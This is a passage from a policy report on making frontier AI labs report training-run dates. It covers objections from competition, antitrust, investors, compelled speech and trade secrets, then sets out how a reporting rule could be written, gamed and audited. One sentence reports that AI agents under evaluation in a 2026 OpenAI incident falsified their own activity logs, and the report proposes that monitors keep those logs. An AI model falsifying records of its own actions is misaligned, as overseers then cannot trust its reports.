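The European and Californian rules together would sometimes be enough to work out when pretraining ended. If the lab's AB 2013 documentation showed that pretraining began on 1 March, and the European form showed that it lasted 90 days, the AI Office could calculate that it ended on 30 May. But an error in either figure would make the end date wrong. If the start date came instead from small experiments on 10 January, the AI Office would calculate an end date of 10 April, seven weeks too early.

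A small change to the European form would fix this for most released models. The Commission could replace the form's single entry with start and end dates for pretraining and for each substantial stage of post-training. Because the code is voluntary, a company could still document training time in its own way. To bind every company, the Commission would have to use the AI Act itself. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission set measurement methods and amend Annex XI through delegated acts, which do not need a new law. The AI Office can already request information that is not on the form if it needs it for its tasks, and it could start by asking the largest labs for the dates of their last few runs.

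That would still leave out cancelled models and the date when staff first used each model. California could get that date by adding one line to the internal-use reports that large developers already file. It could also add training dates to the public transparency reports, but the requirement would have to cover every substantial model from a frontier developer, or most of Anthropic's recent models might be left out. Restoring the dates of last use to AB 2013 would be an even smaller change, but a less useful one. A lab may use the same text for several models, so the last date would not necessarily mark the end of any one run, and the law would still have no penalty.

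New York's office might be able to do this with a rule, if it also required updates more often than every two years. At the federal level, the dates would fit well in the quarterly filings that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. The group's blueprint would let the regulator decide how to measure what is reported, so Congress might only need to list the timing of training runs among the subjects of the filings. The filings could also cover cancelled and internal models, which no release-day report could do.

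## Competitive and legal objections to disclosure

A competitor could combine a list of training dates with other facts and learn things that a lab would rather keep private, even though the list contains no code, training data or model weights. The most useful analysis of these commercial risks is about a different subject, labs' internal use of AI. A lab could also ask a court to block the reporting requirement. No court has yet ruled on a requirement like this one, so the legal arguments come from disputes over training data, drug prices and company emissions.

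### What a rival could learn

A rival that knew a run's length could multiply it by the number of chips and their speed to estimate how much computing the run took. Suppose outside estimates put a lab's cluster at 80,000 to 120,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A rival that guessed that pretraining took 60 to 120 days would estimate a total between 1.7 × 10^26 and 5.0 × 10^26 operations, a threefold range. If the lab reported 90 days, the range would narrow to between 2.5 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26.

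A rival could use its estimate of training compute to work out how much text the model was trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the rival takes a middle figure of 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and guesses from the finished model's speed and price that it uses 500 billion parameters per token, then the model was trained on about 100 trillion tokens. If the model's loss were also published, the rival could compare the efficiency of its own training. If it had needed 6 × 10^26 operations to reach the same loss on the same text, it would know that someone had found a recipe about twice as efficient and that the recipe was worth looking for, though it wouldn't know what the recipe was.

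Separate figures for each stage could reveal a change in a lab's strategy. If a lab reported 90 days of pretraining and 15 of post-training for one model, then 60 days of each for the next, a rival would see that post-training had grown from a seventh of the training time to half, and might shift its own chips and researchers toward post-training. That could easily be a mistake, because the number of days is a poor measure of how much computing a stage used. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think lasted 21 days, almost half as long as the base model's main run, but used only about 12% as many chip-days.

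Start dates would also help a rival guess the next launch. If the invented lab announced that it began pretraining its next base model on 1 August, a rival that knew Model 1 took 165 days from the start of training to release could expect the new model around 13 January. The rival could then release its own model a week earlier or sign customers to long contracts in December.

A lab could argue that its training times are trade secrets. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), two federal appeals judges' opinions on a drug-price law, discusses an Oregon definition of a trade secret that expressly includes "production data". The data must be known only to certain people in the company and give its user an advantage over competitors. An unpublished training time could meet that test.

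The harm from publishing training times would depend mostly on when they are published. A start date is valuable to a rival during the run, but much less so once the model is on sale. A rival's estimate of the compute used stays valuable for longer, but uncertainty about the number of chips limits that value.

### Delay, summaries and confidential filing

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), examines these risks for a related kind of disclosure. It proposes what labs should disclose about models they use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, writing training data and maintaining core systems. The proposal does not include training times. Charnock and colleagues considered the closest item, how long each internal deployment has been running, but gave it a lower priority.

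They accept that some of their proposed disclosures could reveal research strategy, including the existence of a new pretraining run well before release. They suggest that a lab could tell auditors and regulators immediately which family a model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. For its division of computing power, it could publish only a high-level summary or relative figures. Where no summary would be safe, as with raw chip-hours, it could file the figures confidentially with a regulator or show them to outside reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement.

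Training times are well suited to delayed disclosure. A lab that published a run's dates three months after releasing the model would give away nothing about that launch, although rivals could still use the record of past runs to predict the next one.

Labs could also conceal much of this information by reporting durations on a relative scale. A lab whose cycles fell from 120 days to 108 and then 97 could publish them as 100, 90 and 81. Readers would see the acceleration, but a rival couldn't multiply the figures by a number of chips to estimate the computing power used. However, anyone who learned one true duration could calculate the others. Readers also couldn't compare a relative figure with the number of days that reviewers took to check the model.

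Charnock and colleagues did not test whether these remedies work. Their confidence rests largely on what labs already choose to reveal. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use, so it evidently thought this duration from its development cycle was safe to publish. But it withheld much of the evidence behind METR's review of its pace. A reporting rule would have to deal with both kinds of information, and the date of a finished run looks closer to the kind Anthropic published.

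### Would published figures make labs hurry?

If a lab learned that a competitor had cut its cycle from 120 days to 60, it might test less to shorten its own. Ord argues that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind it, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A small lead would then be worth more, and a competitor's faster cycle would be more alarming. Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about computing power, since a visible shift of chips to internal research could push other labs to speed up their own research.

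Secrecy can also encourage racing. In the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles partly because they believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist. A lab that thinks its rival finishes a model every 30 days might feel less pressure to hurry if it learned the true figure was 90. Labs already advertise their speed, and rivals can count Google's four models in seven weeks without a government report. If labs ever agreed to wait between generations, each would want evidence that the others were waiting too.

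Publishing training times could calm a race between labs or intensify it, depending on whether the times are longer or shorter than competitors had assumed. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk minimal because transparency also improves outside oversight. That argument holds only if someone has the power to act on what the reports reveal. If the regulator does not, publication may intensify the race without any benefit.

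Publishing only an industry average would hide little about individual labs. If three labs report and the average is 90 days, a lab whose own cycle takes 120 days can work out that the other two average 75. Confidential filing avoids this problem unless the figures leak.

### Antitrust

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of information can be evidence of such an agreement or itself a violation. Two Supreme Court cases about the timber trade show roughly which exchanges are legal. In 1921 the Court ruled illegal a scheme in which hardwood makers shared detailed reports of their production, stocks and sales, while the scheme's manager urged them not to overproduce. In 1925 it allowed an association of flooring makers to circulate figures on costs and past sales that didn't show which member had made which deal.

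By that standard, a private exchange of training schedules would be risky. There are few frontier labs, the information would be current, and each figure would be tied to a known company. If every lab then delayed its next training run, customers could argue that the labs had agreed to restrict the supply of better models.

Confidential reports to a government raise little antitrust concern, because each lab files on its own, under a legal duty, and doesn't need to see anyone else's figures. Publishing the reports raises somewhat more, since competitors can sometimes coordinate without an agreement. When Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged for concrete in 1993, hoping to increase competition, average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. If training times were published, each lab might see the others slowing down and feel safe to slow down too.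 Some people who worry about AI would welcome that, but customers might have to wait longer for better products.

Antitrust law is a stronger objection to labs voluntarily exchanging their training timetables than to a reporting requirement. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Even if the suit fails, it gives labs a reason not to publish their timetables voluntarily. A legal requirement would give them a better defence, because they would be publishing to comply with the law rather than by agreement with each other.

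### Investors

A stock-market listing may not make a reporting rule unnecessary, because no securities rule specifically asks how long a model took to train. American public companies must tell investors about known trends and risks that could materially affect their finances, and must report certain events within days. A long delay to a flagship model might be important enough to mention, as Anthropic's October filing shows. But Google's parent company has been publicly traded for two decades, and outsiders still don't know when Gemini 4's pretraining began.

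The law also often allows companies to stay silent. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that leaving out information violates the main rule against securities fraud only if the omission makes one of the company's own statements misleading. A lab that restarted a failed training run could violate the rule if it then told investors its next model was on schedule, but might not if it never discussed the schedule.

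Investors might object that publishing training dates during a run would move share prices for bad reasons. Shareholders might read a longer run as a failure when the lab had paused to investigate a safety problem, and executives who expected that reaction would have a reason not to pause. Executives might also face a lawsuit whenever a run fell behind schedule. These are good arguments against publishing dates during training, but much weaker ones against publishing them after release. Confidential filing creates a smaller problem, because officials would hold information that could move the market, but financial regulators already manage that with bans on trading and leaks.

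### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make companies speak. The closest test so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the California law on summaries of training data. The company sued the state's attorney general on 29 December 2025. The Institute for Law & AI explains that xAI argued the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was unconstitutionally vague. In its request to suspend the law, xAI complained that the disclosures would give competitors "a roadmap" for developing its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

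In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to PPC Land, the judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret but found that xAI had not described its own secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field.

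A lab that objected to reporting training times might meet that requirement more easily. "Our last pretraining run took 97 days" is a precise fact, and the lab could show that nobody outside the company knew it. The lab would still have to persuade a judge that the number was valuable to a competitor.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and they cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the company could lose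 it and still win at trial. Meanwhile Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that compliance ruins an AI company, though a vague summary gives away less than an exact date.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fear that a broad ruling for the company could nullify transparency laws beyond those covering training data, including existing and future ones. Much depends on how strictly a court examines such laws. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest, a law that directly advances it, and a reasonable fit between the two. Courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test to commercial speech. Lawfare warns that the doctrine is becoming less predictable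 and that how a disclosure law is drafted matters more than many policymakers assume.

#### The drug-price ruling

The Oregon law in *Stolfi* applies to drugs that cost at least $100 a month and whose price rose by 10% or more in a year. Manufacturers must report information including their costs, their profits and the reasons for the increase. The state publishes this information but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

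The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in August 2025. Judge Lucy Koh's majority opinion distinguishes reports to a government from messages that a company must deliver to its own customers, such as a health warning on a soda advertisement. Companies routinely file reports with governments on executive pay, chemical use or injuries from medical devices. Koh saw compelling reasons not to presume that every such report needs strict scrutiny, but she treated the drug data as commercial speech and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

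Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, objecting to making companies explain their pricing strategy, which he did not regard as commercial speech. But Koh and Bea agreed that Oregon could require companies to disclose several plainly factual items, including revenue, past prices and how long a drug has been on the market. A training run's duration is much more like those items than like an explanation of strategy.

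Oregon had no data showing that its law reduced drug prices, but Koh, writing for the majority, held that it didn't need any because the law's aim was to give buyers more information. A government that required labs to report training times could similarly claim an interest in knowing how fast AI was developing, without having to prove that the reports would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Oregon's law covers drugs that people can buy, but a useful timing rule would also cover cancelled models and models that only the lab's staff use. A lab could argue that facts about a model it never sold are not commercial speech.

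#### The climate ruling

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The court found that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish their assessments of climate-related financial risk. It reasoned that emissions by others were too remote from the company's own business, and that the risk reports called for subjective predictions that could be ideological.

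The two rulings suggest how the same court might treat different parts of a timing rule:

| What a lab would report | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training for a released model | A company's own emissions, or a drug's time on the market | Lawful |
| The same dates for a cancelled or internal model | None that is close | Uncertain |
| Time that another company spent on a model the lab learned from | Suppliers' emissions | Probably unlawful |
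| The lab's forecast of how fast its cycle will shrink, and how dangerous that would be | Climate risk reports | Probably unlawful |

Even the first row is not certain, because the climate decision was 2–1 and other courts could review it. The dissenting judge thought that facts about a whole company do not become commercial speech just because investors find them useful.

Labs could still challenge a reporting requirement as compelled speech even if their reports were confidential. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online companies file confidential assessments of how their services might harm children. The court rejected the argument that a report can't be compelled speech if only the government sees it. Those assessments required companies to give opinions, while reporting training dates would not, so a short factual form is the safest design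 whether the reports are public or confidential.

The Supreme Court may change the test. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, has asked it to overturn the Oregon decision. It objects that the Ninth Circuit let a state justify a disclosure law merely by saying that the law corrects "information asymmetries" (PhRMA, 2026). The objection is serious because a company nearly always knows more about itself than the public does, so the same reasoning could justify almost any demand for information. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether it should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court takes the case and sides with the industry, confidential reports could become as vulnerable as public ones.

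### Taking a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and a trade secret can count as property. Publication destroys a trade secret, so a lab could argue that the government must pay it for making its training times public. xAI made this argument about its datasets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge found it unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", so a better complaint might still succeed.

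PhRMA made a similar claim about Oregon's power to publish trade secrets in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit weighed the economic harm, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action, and found that none supported a claim that every publication would be a taking. Even Bea agreed with the result, because Oregon had long allowed the release of trade secrets in the public interest and companies could not have expected absolute protection.

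AI labs may have a somewhat better trade-secret argument than drug makers. One of the questions before the Supreme Court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. Drug makers have been closely regulated for generations. A lab that trained a model in 2024, when almost no rules applied, could more plausibly claim it expected privacy.

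A legislature could meet much of this objection by announcing in advance what it will publish. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company could reasonably expect secrecy only when the law had explicitly guaranteed it. A rule would therefore be fairly safe if it covered only future runs and stated from the start that the dates would become public after a set delay. The legal risk would be greater if the government collected dates under a promise of secrecy and published them later. Confidential filing takes little from the lab, since competitors never see the dates.

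Oregon's experience suggests a more practical problem, which is that a trade-secret exemption can undermine a disclosure law. By May 2020 drug makers had submitted 1,112 reports and claimed 4,865 trade secrets in them, more than four per report. By the end of 2023 the number of claims had passed 10,500, by PhRMA's count, and the state had never published an item against a company's wishes. If an AI law let labs withhold anything they called a trade secret, they would probably withhold every date, and a register meant to be public could become confidential.

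### What foreign governments could learn

A foreign intelligence service would learn from training dates when a model was worth stealing. The invented lab finished Model 1 on 14 July and released it on 13 August, so for 30 days the weights existed but no outsider could use the model. An agency that knew the finish date could time a break-in for that period, and one that knew when a run had started could choose the most damaging moment to sabotage it. Foreign officials could also use a series of dates to estimate how far ahead American labs were and decide whether to spend more on their own. If only American labs had to report, the United States would learn nothing comparable in return.

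Publishing the dates after a model's release reduces the threat to that model, because the dates are most useful before then. It does less to prevent long-term comparisons, although a capable intelligence service probably has better sources for those than a table of dates.

This objection also applies in part to confidential reporting. A regulator that held every lab's current schedule would give spies a single target instead of several, and its security might be worse than the labs'. Charnock and colleagues recommend encrypted transfers and the other secure channels that auditors already use. These protect a file in transit, but not from a careless official after it arrives. The regulator could reduce the risk by collecting only what it needs, which includes the date a run began but not the data centre's address or the cluster's name. For models with serious military uses, the government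 already runs a classified process and could keep the dates there.

### Do mandates favour the largest labs?

Some critics suspect that big AI companies support regulation because it burdens smaller competitors. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would entrench their companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Both were talking about AI regulation in general, not training times.

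The charge is economically sound. Charnock and colleagues expect reporting on internal models to cost most at the start, when a company sets up its records, and little afterwards for labs that already write detailed safety documents. A fixed cost like this is a bigger burden for a small company, and biggest for a newcomer without such documents.

Reporting a handful of dates, though, would cost very little compared with a frontier training run. A threshold of 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue would also exempt almost every start-up. The threshold would need periodic review. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 35% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the price of 10^26 operations falls by more than three-quarters in five years, and a rule written for the largest companies gradually reaches much smaller ones. Publication might even help newcomers, who would learn how long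 the leaders' work takes while revealing little that the leaders could use.

### Objections that survive confidential filing

The objections differ in how much they depend on who sees the dates and when:

| Objection | Dates published during training | Dates published after release | Dates filed confidentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn a lab's plans | Strong | Weak | Weak unless the filing leaks |
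| Rivals race | Moderate | Moderate | Weak unless the filing leaks |
| Rivals coordinate | Moderate | Weak | Very weak |
| Investors overreact or sue | Strong | Weak | Very weak |
| The law compels speech | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| The law takes a trade secret | Moderate | Weak if the law gives notice | Very weak |
| Foreign states benefit | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Large labs gain an advantage | Weak | Weak | Weak |

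Of these objections, only the First Amendment could defeat every version of the rule, and it is least likely to defeat one that requires labs to report only a few facts about work they have already done. The risk of foreign espionage is a reason to limit what confidential reports contain and to protect them well, but it does not justify requiring no reports at all.

Several entries in the last column assume that confidential reports stay confidential. Koh points out that the public can sometimes obtain information reported to a government through public records laws, even if the reporting law has no provision on publication. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, but state laws vary, and a competitor could file a request as easily as a journalist could. Officials also change jobs, and someone who had spent two years reading every lab's training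 schedule would be an attractive hire for any of them. That person could remember the important numbers without taking any documents.

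## How a reporting rule could be written and checked

A legislature that wanted training dates despite these objections would have to decide which labs must report, what they must time, and who sees the results. The most useful rule would require the largest labs to report a few dates soon after each event, and would make most of those dates public later.

### Which labs and which runs

GovAI suggests that strong reporting duties are most justified for companies whose AI systems are at the frontier in doing AI research, or above some meaningful level of ability at it. This criterion fits the worry about self-improving AI, but someone has to test a model before applying the criterion, whereas a lab can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins. A rule could therefore cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, plus any whose models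 reach a set score on tests of AI research ability.

A covered company should report its smaller runs too, since a substantial round of post-training may use less than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 operations per run would include nearly every run that matters. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 chips pass that threshold in about three days and 10,000 chips in about 29. The European Union already uses the same threshold, so labs have to track it already. The rule should also cover any smaller run that produces a model the lab's researchers adopt for their own work.

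Casper and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for spending, because a lab could stay below a single threshold by changing its mixture of data. Data written by people is expensive but needs almost no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot. Their definition of a developer also includes companies in a formal partnership. Otherwise, one company could pretrain a model and its partner post-train it, and neither might have to report the whole process.

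### Starting and stopping the clocks

Each reported period should start and end with an event that leaves a trace in computer records. For example, the training period could start on the day training first changed the model's weights, rather than the day the team "began work" on the model, which is a matter of opinion.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The lab runs its first experiment for a planned base model | Pretraining starts |
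| Pretraining | Training first changes the weights that later become the base model | The lab saves the version that it will post-train |
| Post-training | Training first changes that saved version | The lab saves the final weights of the new model |
| Internal use | Researchers or AI agents first use the new model for AI research | The lab withdraws it |
| Wait for release | The lab saves the final weights | The first outside customer gets access |

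Preparation will always be the hardest of these stages to time exactly, because an idea may circulate for years before anyone plans a model around it. It still needs to be timed separately, or labs will include as much of it in pretraining as they like.

A lab should report separate dates for each round of post-training, since a record of pretraining alone could miss an acceleration. It should also mark the days on which it used automatically checked rewards.

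A lab should report separate dates for runs that overlap and include an entry for each abandoned run. For any pause longer than two days, it should report whether the cause was a fault, a shortage of chips or a deliberate wait. A lab that updates a model every night could file an entry for the version its staff are using on the first day of each month.

Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude purely protective work, such as removing child abuse images from training data, from their cost and computing totals. Otherwise a lab could avoid regulation by doing less protective work. If a rule required labs to report dates, excluding this work would leave gaps in the timeline. It would be better to record it under its own label, so that nobody mistakes a long safety review for slow research.

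### Who receives the dates, and when

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that details of current and upcoming training runs should go only to governments, while information about risks should also reach other developers and independent experts. It recommends that the government body have strong information security, technical skill, independence, and the legal authority to respond. The EU's AI Office is the obvious recipient in Europe. For the United States, the paper's candidates include the Commerce Department's AI testing institute and export-control bureau.

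The officials who receive labs' training dates should not also approve releases. GovAI warns that badly designed powers could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one, and an official who knew every lab's schedule would know when a delay would do the most harm.

Labs could file a report of a line or two within seven days of starting or stopping a training or post-training run, or of first using a model internally. Each quarter, an executive would sign a statement confirming that nothing was missing. Yearly reports would be easier to prepare but would arrive too late to warn anyone.

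Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, goes further and suggests that companies share the expected start and end dates before a run begins. Government testers could then have staff ready when the model is finished, which might shorten the review. But plans change, and a forecast is more sensitive than a record of a finished run. A lab could give its expected finish date only to the testers and face no penalty if the date turned out to be wrong.

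The regulator could publish the dates three months after a model's release, or one year after training ends if the lab never releases the model. It would keep the number of chips and the amount of computing confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a public record of labs' decisions should give a reason and a time limit for anything withheld, and that the existence of a record should be acknowledged even for secret programmes. Applying these rules to training dates would make it harder for labs to withhold every entry permanently by claiming trade secrecy.

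### A completed entry

The invented lab from earlier in the report would file this entry for Model 2:

| Item | Entry | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base A, also used for Model 1 | From 12 December |
| Preparation of Base A | 10 January to 1 March | From 12 December |
| Pretraining of Base A | 1 March to 30 May | From 12 December |
| Resources for pretraining | 100,000 chips, 3.1 × 10^26 operations | No |
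| Post-training of Model 2 | 14 July to 28 August | From 12 December |
| Automatically checked tasks | 24 July to 28 August | From 12 December |
| Resources for post-training | 40,000 chips, 4 × 10^25 operations | No |
| Earlier model used in the research | Model 1, from 14 July | From 12 December |
| First research use of Model 2 | 30 August | From 12 December |
| Release | 12 September | At once |
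| Long pauses and abandoned runs | None | From 12 December |
| Changes to the counting rules | None | At once |

This entry would show how long post-training took and that preparation of the base model had begun in January, which the 30-day gap between releases does not show. The lab could copy most of it from the entry for Model 1 and would only have to add the new dates.

### How a lab could manipulate the dates

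Labs could have reasons to misreport their times, either as shorter to impress investors or as steady to reassure regulators. Suppose a lab's pretraining runs took 120, 108 and 97 days. If the rule asked for a single figure covering both preparation and pretraining, the lab could count no preparation for the first model, 12 days for the second and 23 for the third, and report 120 days for all three.

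Rosenbacke and colleagues expect labs to start counting a model's building time late and stop early, so they propose timing each stage separately, from the first training run to release. To start late, a lab might train for three weeks, call this a "stability test", copy the resulting weights into a new job and count only from that job's first day. Its 90-day run would then appear to take 69 days. Under the definitions above, the three weeks count as pretraining, because pretraining starts when training first changes the weights that later become the base model. If the lab had thrown those weights away and kept only what it had learned, the three weeks would count as preparation.

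A lab could avoid a threshold by splitting a run. It could divide 3.1 × 10^26 operations into four parts, each below 10^26, and call each part a separate model. A rule could prevent this by counting the computing used for all of a model's earlier versions toward its total. A lab could also release a half-trained base model to everyone, then continue training it as though it were somebody else's work. Casper and colleagues generally exempt free, openly available models from a developer's total, but suggest counting those the same developer released recently, for instance in the previous six months. A timing rule could require the lab to name the earlier model, whatever its age.

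Relabelling is harder to prevent, because companies disagree in good faith about where pretraining ends. If the invented lab moved the last 20 days of pretraining into post-training, its figures for Model 1 would change from 90 and 45 days to 70 and 65. The total would still be 135 days, so the regulator should always publish the total next to the figures for each stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to publish any change to the counting rules. The lab should also have to recalculate its last few entries under the new rules, because otherwise a change of definition could look like faster training.

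If reporting duties began with training, a lab could not avoid them by keeping a model internal. It might still claim that nobody was using the model for research, so its access records matter. Those records must include automated research, since a lab could put a thousand AI agents to work on a model before any employee used it.

AI agents could also corrupt the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs. They recommend that the system monitoring an agent, and never the agent itself, log the agent's actions. Records of training dates should come from the software that assigns chips to jobs, and agents should not have permission to edit those records.

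Kolt and colleagues propose legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. They also favour a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability that results from taking part. A modest version would not penalise a lab that found and corrected its own mistake within 30 days.

### What auditors and outsiders could check

An auditor inside the lab would have the best evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep both clocks, hold the raw logs and timestamps, and audit a sample of decisions. Until such a supervisor exists, the lab would keep the clocks itself, disclose that it does so, and publish its definitions. A regulator could require a daily hash of the logs to keep the lab from rewriting them later, since any edit would produce a different hash. This wouldn't prove that the original logs were accurate.

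A larger sample is more likely to catch false entries. Suppose a lab files 100 entries and five have false dates. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, and checking 30 raises the chance to 84%. Full-size pretraining runs are so rare that the auditor could check all of them and sample only the smaller runs. METR's independent assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic in October 2026 is a precedent for this kind of access.

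Outsiders would have less information. Belfield suggests comparing a run's length with the computing it used, the size of its dataset and the model's expected abilities, because these should be roughly in proportion. The sample entry lists 3.1 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, so over 90 days each chip must sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If the lab claimed 60 days, the figure would be 6 × 10^14, which would be questionable on a chip with a maximum of 10^15. If it claimed 81 days, the figure would be 4.4 × 10^14, which nobody would notice. The check could therefore expose a large lie but not a 10% one, even though a regulator would be looking for trends such as a 10% fall per cycle.

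| Evidence | What it can confirm | Main weakness | Reliability for dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data centre and its power source | They don't show what the chips are doing | Poor |
| Electricity readings | Days when a cluster became busy or idle | Other work can fill the gap between runs | Fair if the cluster only trains models |
| Chip purchases | The most computing the lab could have done | Rented chips are missing | Poor |
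| Cloud invoices | When the lab rented chips | Many labs own some of their chips | Fair |
| Cluster logs and saved models | The start and end of each job | The lab controls the originals | Good with an auditor inside, otherwise poor |

Belfield gives no error rates for his cross-checks, so these ratings are rough judgements. He argues that a one-gigawatt cluster is really only economical for a frontier training run, and that it will become increasingly obvious where such runs take place. But knowing the location would not reveal when a lab moved from one stage of training to the next. If a lab finished pretraining on Monday and started reinforcement learning on the same chips on Tuesday, its electricity use might show little sign of the switch.

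### What reporting would cost

Belfield expects the burden to be small because companies already know when, where and how they will carry out a frontier run. Dates are also easier to report than computing power, because a job's start time needs no estimate, while a lab may have to estimate how much computing power an outside provider used to answer its queries. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates if the lab explained them in an itemised report that auditors could check. The extra work would be matching thousands of jobs to the right models, recording which version came from which, and having someone sign the result.

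By a rough calculation, reporting would cost a lab about $1 million in the first year and $600,000 a year after that. This assumes 200 working days to set up the system, five more for each of 20 entries a year, $2,000 per day of specialist time, and perhaps $400,000 a year for an outside audit. One analyst estimates that training a large model can cost up to $400 million. At that price, the first year's reporting would add about 0.25% to the cost of a single model, or 2.5% if reporting cost ten times as much as assumed here.

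Earlier reporting schemes suggest that a vague form is a bigger danger than one that is expensive to complete. In 2025 the G7 countries launched a voluntary scheme in which organisations publish answers to 39 questions about how they manage AI risks. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first 24 submissions, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and many did not distinguish current practices from planned ones.

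The answers were therefore hard to compare and verify, and they contained few numbers. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures, minimum expectations, short examples of good answers and a note of which parts an independent auditor had checked. They also heard that companies spent time deciding what to include because they could answer in any form. A fixed one-page table of dates might be quicker to complete as well as easier to compare.

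Small companies had particular trouble with the G7 questions because they lacked staff and often could not see what their suppliers did. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that smaller developers could share supervisory services, which would reduce the fixed cost but not remove it. High reporting thresholds would exempt most small developers.

### Four ways to disclose

Governments could collect similar information in several ways, with different risks.

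| Design | What the regulator learns | What the public learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public times for each model | Each lab's cycle | The same, immediately | Rivals and foreign governments can use fresh dates |
| Confidential filing, later publication | Each lab's cycle, chips and computing | Each lab's cycle, after a delay | A leak before publication |
| Industry-wide ranges | Each lab's cycle | Only the fastest and slowest times | The public misses an acceleration at one lab |
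| Daily compute spending | How much each lab spends on training | The same, almost live | Labs react to each other's spending and race |

Immediate publication would let journalists and researchers spot errors quickly, and the regulator could not quietly ignore a worrying trend. Delaying publication until after a model's release would reduce the commercial harm but lose much of the early warning. Confidential filing would give the regulator that warning straight away.

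Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might build confidential reporting systems that produce industry-wide totals. A published range protects companies better than a table of names, but it can hide a large change at one lab. Suppose five labs have cycles of 40, 60, 90, 120 and 150 days, and the lab at 120 days cuts its cycle to 60. The published range remains 40 to 150. Publishing individual entries without the labs' names would not reliably hide who filed them. Kolt and colleagues caution that readers can sometimes work out who filed an anonymous report. For example, a training run that ended two weeks before a famous release would be easy to identify.

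Labs could instead be required to publish an audited total of their compute spending for each day, divided between training models and running them. Nobody would have to define a model generation, and a sudden surge would be visible at once, even in a secret project. Rival labs would have a strong reason to watch each other's figures and call attention to any surge.

But spending can't show how long a cycle takes. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a lab that uses them all day spends $4.8 million. A lab that does one 120-day run and a lab that does two consecutive 60-day runs would each spend $576 million and have the same daily record. It is also hard to separate training a model from running it in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to grade. A lab could label some of that work as ordinary use. Live figures, which are meant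 to reveal a race between labs, might even start one.

Compute records would be more useful as a confidential check on reported dates. Suppose a lab's records showed nine million chip-days of training in one quarter, but its entries accounted for only seven million. The auditor would ask whether the other two million went to small experiments or to a run the lab had not reported.

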